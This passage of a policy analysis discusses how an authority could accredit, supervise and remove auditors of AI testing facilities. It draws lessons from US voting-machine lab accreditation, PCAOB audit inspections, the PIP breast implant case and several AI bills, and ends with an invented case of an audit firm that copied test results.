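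The three laboratories that applied, Ciber, SysTest and Wyle, were all on the association's old list. The commission hired an assessor, who judged them by the same international standard that NIST used. SysTest and Wyle passed in August 2006, but Ciber did not. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Ciber was the largest laboratory testing the software in US voting systems.

The commission told Ciber to develop its own standard tests and stop relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers. It also wanted a quality control system to ensure Ciber had carried out all the required tests. A second visit in December found significant improvements but also unresolved faults. Several answers in Ciber's written response, sent in January, were "TBD".

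The commission published nothing about the failed assessment until 26 January 2007, although newspapers had reported it earlier that month. It believed it was improper to release information about an incomplete assessment. Withholding that information is usually fair to an applicant, but Americans were already voting on systems Ciber had tested. Democracy Now!'s *Voting Machine Testing Lab Suspended over Lax Methods* quotes the computer scientist Aviel Rubin, who said that the finding called those systems into question. The commission did not draw conclusions about a laboratory's past work in its assessments.

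In May 2007 Wyle announced that it had hired two former Ciber employees. The commission asked Ciber about this, and in June the commission's executive director recommended ending the review (Wilkey 2007, *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*). Ciber never received interim accreditation. It later qualified through the normal process, and by May 2009 the commission listed it as accredited.

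#### What happened to the others

In October 2008, NIST suspended the accreditation of SysTest, which had passed both the interim and the normal process. NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008) describes a visit by eight observers, who watched staff apparently running tests for the first time. SysTest had moved some of its experienced testers to state certification work, and one of its staff had given a client the impression that the client's equipment would pass.

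NIST suspended SysTest a week before the presidential election. The decision did not affect machines already in use, but New York allowed only accredited laboratories to test its new machines and considered suspending that testing, according to the blog post *NY's Testing Lab's Accreditation Pulled* (2008). The federal suspension lasted until March 2009.

Today's two laboratories both have links to the 2006 applicants. NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025) lists SLI Compliance under SysTest's old laboratory code, so SLI appears to be the same laboratory under a new name. Pro V&V's director, Jack Cobb, was one of the two people who moved from Ciber to Wyle. The commission's findings against Ciber concerned its management and procedures, not Cobb. An AI authority that rejects a firm should expect some of its staff to reappear at other firms, and should assess them individually.

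The commission showed that a regulator can refuse the largest firm in a market of three just before an election. The other two laboratories passed, and most AI authorities would want at least two such alternatives before relying on a similar emergency programme.

### Ways to stretch a small supply

The times and costs below are rough estimates for the imaginary country with 24 facilities.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Cost | Effect on independence |
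|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams | Weeks | A supervisor's time | Fair, if the supervisor understands the work |
| A separate signatory | Weeks | Part of a second firm's fee | Good for tests with definite answers, weaker for judgements |
| Public audit team | One to two years | About $2 million a year for six auditors | Strong, except at the state's own facilities |
| Foreign auditors | Months, once another country has a scheme | Low | Avoids local ties, but not ties to global developers |
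| Paid training | Six to 18 months | About $1.2 million for 12 people | Strong, if trainees don't leave for developers |
| Temporary waivers | Days | Almost nothing | Weakens it, though publication and an expiry date limit the damage |

In a mixed team, a firm without ties leads the audit and borrows an expert who has ties. Similarly, under the EAC manual, an accredited laboratory can use an outside laboratory that has conflicts if one of the accredited laboratory's employees is present and directly supervises the tests. That employee must be free of conflicts, be competent to supervise the tests, and have no financial interest in the outside laboratory.

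The commission generally limits this to peripheral work, such as electrical tests, and reserves security testing for accredited laboratories. An AI authority could similarly let a borrowed expert help interpret transcripts but not test the network boundary. Under the FRONTIER bill, a licensed IVO couldn't use a conflicted subcontractor even to help interpret transcripts, because subcontractors must meet the same conflict rules.

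An authority can also let a firm with minor ties run the tests, provided that a signatory from a firm without ties chooses the sample and the tests. If the signatory repeats a random tenth of the tests, there is only a 10% chance of finding a single concealed fault. The signatory's own firm should therefore repeat every critical test, which software makes fairly cheap. This arrangement is less useful for interviews, because the signatory can't know what the interviewer chose not to ask.

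A public team of six auditors, each spending 160 days a year on audits, could carry out eight audits a year. It would be most valuable as a reserve for operators with no eligible firm, and it could do back-checks at other times. At $350,000 per auditor for pay, equipment and overheads, it would cost $2.1 million a year. The main difficulty would again be competing with AI companies for staff.

Recognising foreign auditors would be quick if another country had already approved some, but no country appears to have a scheme for approving auditors of testing facilities yet. Foreign firms may also be less independent than they look. Irregular is Israeli and Apollo Research is British, but both have worked with OpenAI. Keeping foreign auditors out of the most sensitive facilities would leave the hardest audits to the country's few qualified domestic auditors.

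Paid training is the best long-term remedy because it can bring in people who have never worked for an AI developer. An authority could teach experienced network auditors how agents behave in tests. Twelve places at $100,000 each, including pay during the course, would cost $1.2 million. If AI companies hired a quarter of the trainees within a year, nine would remain, half of the 18 auditors the country needs. The authority could require trainees to do two years of audit work or repay part of the cost. NTIA also recommends more investment in training and suggests that visible demand would help persuade students that AI assurance is a real career.

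### Waivers that expire

If none of these remedies produces an auditor in time, the authority may have to relax a rule. The current EAC manual is a good model. It permits emergency accreditation only if the country has a significant need that existing laboratories can't meet, the shortage may disrupt federal elections, and NIST can't recommend new laboratories soon enough. The commission must publish its reasons. The laboratory must still pass a proper assessment, and its accreditation is limited in scope and expires on a fixed date.

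The 2006 interim programme largely worked this way. It closed in March 2007, soon after NIST supplied its first list, and it held Ciber to the normal technical standard despite the urgency. An AI authority should be just as reluctant to waive its competence requirements.

A waiver for an AI auditor could cover one audit of one operator. The public notice should name the auditor and the operator, describe the conflict, explain why nobody else was available and list the safeguards. The authority should not grant the same pair a second waiver the following year. It should never waive the bans on owning shares in the operator, reviewing one's own work or taking a fee that depends on the result. If these bans rule out every available firm, it would be safer to limit the facility to less dangerous tests until the public team can visit.

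Operators may complain that they are paying for a shortage they didn't cause. This is reasonable from a small non-profit evaluator, and the authority could give such evaluators priority for the public team. It is less convincing from a large developer that has hired or consulted most of the country's experts.

### A yearly count of auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers monitor the supply of auditors when they introduce audit requirements, and consider training or encouraging new firms if a few firms dominate the market. Section 7 of the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER bill would assign this monitoring to the GAO, which would report every year to two congressional committees on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity to meet demand and the barriers facing new ones. The GAO would also evaluate how independent IVOs are from the AI industry and recommend improvements.

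The first report would be due within a year of enactment, perhaps only six months after the licensing rules, so the GAO might find few licensed IVOs or none. That finding would still be useful, because Congress would learn early that the system had stalled. But the report would cover only IVOs, so a law on testing facilities would need to require a similar report.

For each operator, the authority should also count the approved firms that have no disqualifying tie and can start within three months, because even with eight approved firms nationally, an operator may have only one eligible firm. It should publish the lowest count, the average wait for an audit and the number of waivers. If an operator has fewer than two such firms, it can't have both an audit and a back-check by private firms, so the authority should assign one of them to the public team.

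## Supervising auditors and withdrawing approval

An auditor that deserved approval may later stop deserving it. SysTest, a laboratory that tested voting machines, passed two federal assessments before NIST suspended it. The work of a small firm that audits AI testing facilities could decline as badly if it lost two good people or took on too much work. The approving authority therefore has to keep checking its auditors. This is hard because an auditor that reports few faults may be visiting well-run facilities or may be doing poor work.

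### What each tool can detect

| Tool | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | Changes in staff, owners or funding; more audits than the staff could have done | Anything the firm leaves out |
| File inspection | Skipped tests, documents used in place of tests, copied results | Faults that the auditors never recorded |
| Observing an audit | Whether the staff know how to do the tests | How they work when nobody is watching |
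| Back-check | Faults that the auditors missed | Faults that both teams miss |
| Comparing firms' findings | Firms that deserve a closer look | Whether a firm is lenient or has better clients |
| Complaints and whistleblowers | Pressure from clients, hidden ties, invented evidence | Anything that people are afraid to report |

An annual return depends on the firm's honesty, but comparing the audits it reports with the staff time it had available can expose a problem. A firm with five auditors, each with 160 audit days, has 800 days in total. If it reports ten audits that should take 120 days each, or 1,200 days in total, it has either skipped a third of the work or used people it hasn't declared.

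Inspectors can review files only if auditors keep them. AB 1405 as enacted (text on CalMatters) requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, and the FRONTIER bill would require IVOs to keep it for five. AB 1405 relies mainly on complaints for supervision and does not provide for routine inspections. It protects whistleblowers on audit firms' staff, but not an operator's engineer who reports that the auditors skipped half the tests.

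### Good facilities or weak audits

Suppose eight firms audit similar facilities and report an average of eight serious faults per ten audits, but one of them reports only two. If faults occur independently, a firm that averages eight would report two or fewer 1.4% of the time:

e⁻⁸ × (1 + 8 + 8²/2) = 0.014

With eight firms, however, there is about a 10% chance that at least one would have such a low count by luck. The firm might also have better clients, especially if operators choose their own auditors. Assigning auditors at random removes most of the difference in clients.

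The authority can learn more by sending a second team to some of the same facilities without showing it the firm's findings. The team would work partly from saved settings, because operators will have fixed the faults the firm reported. In this invented example, the firm reported four faults at five facilities:

| | If the audits are weak | If the facilities are good |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the firm reported | 4 | 4 |
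| Faults the second team found | 12 | 4 |
| Faults both found | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the second team's faults that the firm had reported | 25% | 75% |
| Estimated total number of faults | 4 × 12 / 3 = 16 | 4 × 4 / 3 ≈ 5 |

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes the two teams find faults independently. If some faults are hard for anyone to find, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

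A test with only four faults is also unreliable, because a firm that finds only half of all faults would still find at least three of the four 31% of the time. The authority could instead ask a few operators to plant a total of 20 harmless faults before their audits. The same firm would find at least 15 of those only 2% of the time.

Suspicious patterns in the results can also help the authority find unreliable audits. In Gujarat, auditors' pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. If nearly all the stop drills an audit firm reports take nine minutes against a limit of ten, an inspector should ask for the original timings. The authority should not reward firms for the number of faults they report, because they would start reporting trivial ones.

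### How the US audit regulator inspects firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

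PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how a regulator supervises an audit firm. Inspectors reviewed parts of 64 Deloitte audits. They chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies current topics chose the other four. In three of the 64, they concluded that Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. At one client, for example, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of prices used to record some revenue.

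The board calls this a Part I.A deficiency, which doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong. Inspectors have only the auditor's records and the client's public statements, and they can't question the client's managers or examine its books. An authority for AI testing facilities could find out more by sending someone to repeat the tests on site.

The law lets the board publish criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months. An AI authority could also give auditors time to improve weak procedures in private, but not if a current certificate might be wrong.

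Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
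| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

According to the PCAOB, the audit deficiency rate across all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the rate improved at a broad range of firms in 2025.

### The dispute over the falling rates

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) gives reasons for scepticism. It calculates that the Big Four rate would have been 14% to 17% in 2025 if earlier trends had continued, and puts the odds that the fall from 20% to 8% was due to chance at 1 in 14,000.

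The post suggests that the board may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings privately before publication. The four latest reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July, whereas all four from the previous year had the same date. The post suggests that the board may have removed some findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

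The odds of 1 in 14,000 rule out luck but don't show that either the firms or the regulator changed. The board warns that it inspects a different mix of audits each year, so an easier selection could also have lowered the rate. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, makes a similar point about comparing years and adds that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors rarely see enough to know whether the accounts are wrong.

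In 2025 the board's staff still found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they inspected, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This is evidence against general leniency, but not against the leniency towards the four largest firms suspected in the post.

The audits chosen at random are better evidence of ordinary quality. None of Deloitte's 24 randomly chosen audits in 2024 and 2025 had a Part I.A deficiency. But if the true rate were 12%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no deficiencies in 24 audits (0.88²⁴). An AI authority should choose a larger share of audits at random and publish their results separately. It should also publish how many draft findings it dropped after firms objected. The public could then see whether a fall in the deficiency rate came from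 changes in the audits, in how they were selected or in the supervisor's decisions.

The board's chairman, Logothetis, proposes a different change to the inspections in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. He wants them to concentrate on each firm's quality-control system and use file reviews to see how well it works. He argues that audit failures are usually symptoms of a bad system, and gives the example of Marcum, an accounting firm that regulators accused of growing faster than it could manage. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved amendments to the rule on those systems on 2 November 2026. An AI authority could inspect both the systems and most of the files in its early years, when there would be only a few dozen audits a year.

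### The PIP breast implants

In 2010, the French authorities established that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet medical standards. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body, the outside assessor that EU law required. TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design and carry out surveillance once they were on sale, according to the National Law Review.

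TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not inspect the implants or PIP's business records, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, and she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

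The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court also held that their role was to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to national law.

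*PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (van Leeuwen, 2017) explains that national courts disagreed about how far a certifier's duties extended before the ruling. They continued to disagree afterwards. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

A duty to follow up warning signs does little if auditors never check the records where those signs would appear. PIP's silicone purchases would have been in its invoices, just as Harbour's overflow range was in its cloud bills. A law on testing facilities should therefore require auditors to check some independent records every year, even when they have no reason to suspect a problem.

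The EU began tightening its supervision before the ruling. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help a national authority examine a notified body. The Medical Devices Regulation, which the EU adopted two months after the ruling, made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years. It also requires national authorities to visit each notified body every year and to watch its staff working at a manufacturer's premises.

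Few notified bodies had qualified to assess devices when the EU Medical Device Regulation started to apply in 2021. Two years later the EU postponed deadlines for older devices, partly because there were too few assessors. An AI authority could cause a similar shortage of auditors if it tightened its approval rules faster than audit firms could meet them.

### Grounds for removing an auditor

The table compares the grounds for withdrawing approval in SB 813 (GovBuddy text), AB 1405 and the FRONTIER bill (U.S. House of Representatives text).

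| Problem | SB 813: losing a designation | AB 1405: removal from the register | FRONTIER bill: losing a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules or standards | The agency must consider it | Any violation of the Act is a ground | Revocation if the IVO breaches its duties, or departs from its approved plan in a way that materially impairs its work |
| False information | The agency must consider material misrepresentations | Only if it violates the Act | Revocation if the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate |
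| Lost independence | The agency must consider conflicts that impair independence | A violation of the Act's independence rules | Revocation if a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry |
| Poor security | The agency must consider lapses in cybersecurity | No specific ground | No specific ground |
| Outdated methods | No specific ground | No specific ground | Revocation |
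| A verified model proves too risky | No specific ground | No specific ground | Revocation, unless the IVO shows that it gave adequate warning |
| Procedure | The agency has to write one | Written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem | Left mostly to regulations, with advice from expert panels |

Under AB 1405, a firm with an out-of-date address could stay on the register by correcting it, but a firm that fabricated a test could not remedy the violation. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant in good standing has violated the Act, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which investigates. Losing a designation under SB 813 is a lighter penalty, because an auditor can work without one.

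The FRONTIER bill is the strictest because officials would have to revoke a licence once they had made one of the listed findings. In a small market, this could make them more lenient, because an official has a strong reason not to make a finding that will remove one of only three available auditors. The bill also requires the department to specify when an IVO must take corrective action, so the regulations could add a lesser penalty. An authority for testing facilities should be able to order corrections and to narrow, suspend or withdraw an approval.

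### Losing a licence because a model failed

Under the FRONTIER bill, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. It would keep the licence only if it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

The rule is meant to stop auditors from passing dangerous models, but it has no exception for reasonable care. A competent IVO could lose its licence for missing a flaw that nobody knew about. It could also lose its licence without an accident. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and officials could later disagree with the IVO about that balance.

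An IVO would therefore have good reason to warn about nearly everything. Suppose its licence is worth $5 million and mentioning a weakness in a report costs it $500. The IVO would then gain financially by mentioning any weakness that, if left out, had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing it the licence ($500 / $5 million). A developer might receive 200 recommendations and have trouble finding the five that matter. Because officials would judge the recommended corrections after a failure, the IVO might also recommend drastic ones, such as delaying a release. It would seldom confirm that a developer's corrections were adequate, because it could not then blame the developer if they failed.

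Some extra caution would be useful, since an IVO also has a reason to please the developer that hires it. But the fear of losing its licence might not cancel out the wish to please its client, because an IVO could protect its licence with a long list of warnings and still keep the client with a friendly summary.

If an auditor misses a fault at a testing facility, the authority should investigate before deciding whether to withdraw approval. It could give a second auditor the same access, without describing the fault, and see whether that auditor finds it. The authority should withdraw approval if the original auditor skipped or faked required tests, or repeatedly missed faults that competent auditors find. It should also count false alarms in its back-checks, so that auditors can't protect themselves by reporting every possible fault.

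### Immunity for licensed auditors

The bill would bar lawsuits against an IVO for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, provided that the IVO held a licence at the time. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A claimant has to show that the wrongdoer acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm was very likely to outweigh the good. The bill would require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Claimants could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. A bank that lost $2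 billion could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

The immunity would not cover ordinary incidents, such as those of 2026, because it applies only to catastrophic risks. It also would not cover the annual compliance auditors, or a facility auditor that was not an IVO and had not assessed the model.

The case for immunity is that few firms would accept the work without it. In the insurance example, a $10 billion accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If a court would make the auditor pay 5% of the damage, the auditor's expected loss is $500,000 a year, more than a $400,000 audit fee. A small company with $3 million in assets might accept the work anyway, because it can't lose more than it has. A large accounting firm would have far more to lose and might decline, even though its many other clients would make it less dependent on AI developers.

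The argument against immunity is that it gives IVOs less reason to be careful. Section 5 of the bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, so a careless IVO would have little to lose except its licence, and a firm that planned to leave the business would care less about losing that. Injured people may also need to sue an auditor because the company it audited is bankrupt, as PIP was by the time Schmitt went to court.

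A cap on damages would be a better compromise for testing facilities. The law could make negligent auditors liable for up to ten times their fee, or $4 million in this example, and require them to insure against it. The same catastrophe would then add at most $4,000 a year to an auditor's expected losses. The cap should not apply to auditors who knowingly issue a false certificate. Capped liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, but $4 million would cover very little of the harm from a $10 billion accident, so compensation would have to come mainly from developers, operators and their insurers.

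### A procedure for withdrawing approval

The authority needs a procedure that protects the public quickly but gives the auditor a fair hearing. It could take these steps:

1. Copy the auditor's files before anyone can change them.
2. Bar the auditor from starting new audits if there is evidence that it missed an obvious critical fault or invented a test. Mark its certificates "under review" on the public web page.
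3. Suspend any certificate that rests on doubtful evidence about the facility's boundary, monitoring or ability to stop a test, and recheck those facilities first.
4. Send the auditor the evidence in writing and give it 15 business days to reply.
5. Have an official who took no part in the investigation decide what to do.
6. Decide separately what happens to each certificate.
7. Publish the decision and allow an appeal, but keep the decision in force in the meantime.

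Neither California's two Acts nor the FRONTIER bill's sections on licensing and assessment have a rule for reports that an auditor issued before losing its approval. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a notified body's sound certificates can remain valid for nine months after it loses its designation. The national authority must first confirm that the products are safe, and another notified body must take responsibility for them in writing and complete its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A law on AI testing facilities could copy the nine-month limit, provided that no certificate outlasts its original expiry date.

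### An auditor with 12 certificates

Tern Assurance, an invented firm, has eight auditors and 12 current certificates, half of them in a country with 24 testing facilities. A back-check reveals that a machine has an open internet connection, which Tern had reported as closed. Tern's file contains test results for 80 machines, and every response time matches the previous year's to the millisecond because someone has copied the old results.

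The authority bars Tern from new audits the next day and copies all its files. Within a week, inspectors find copied results in two more of the 12 files. The same lead auditor signed all three, as well as two others that look genuine. Other lead auditors signed the remaining seven.

| Certificates | Evidence in the files | First response | Rechecks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Copied connection tests | Suspended | Full audits by other firms | Withdrawn; each facility gets a new certificate when it passes |
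| 2 | Genuine results, same lead auditor | Suspended for two days | The public audit team repeats all the critical checks | Restored for up to nine months |
| 7 | Genuine results, other lead auditors | In force, but under review | Connection script at all seven; full back-checks of three drawn by lot | In force for up to nine months |

Tern replies that it has dismissed the lead auditor, that nobody else knew, and that it will check its files more carefully. But a second Tern auditor had reviewed and approved all three files. According to its annual return, Tern also had only 1,280 audit days (8 × 160) for work that needed 1,440 (12 × 120). The authority concludes that Tern took on too much work and failed to check the results, so it withdraws Tern's approval. If Tern had found one copied file and reported it itself, a suspension and a correction plan would probably have been enough.

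The three full back-checks find only minor faults. But if two of the seven certificates were unsound, drawing three by lot would miss both 29% of the time, so the authority doesn't leave the seven in force for their full terms. Another approved firm takes over these seven and the two restored certificates until it has completed a new audit.

Cancelling all 12 at once would have been impractical. The country's 18 auditors have just enough time for its 24 annual audits, which take 2,880 working days. Without Tern's eight auditors, the other ten could provide only 1,600. The authority therefore assesses Tern's staff individually, a lesson of the Ciber episode, and lets those who pass join other approved firms. If seven of the eight pass, the country loses one auditor. The authority also keeps a record of who signed and reviewed each file.

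The three operators with copied tests did not know about the copying, so they go to the front of the queue for new audits and can claim their costs from Tern's insurer. The operator with the open connection must also search its records for any agent that used the connection and tell its customers which test results may be unreliable.
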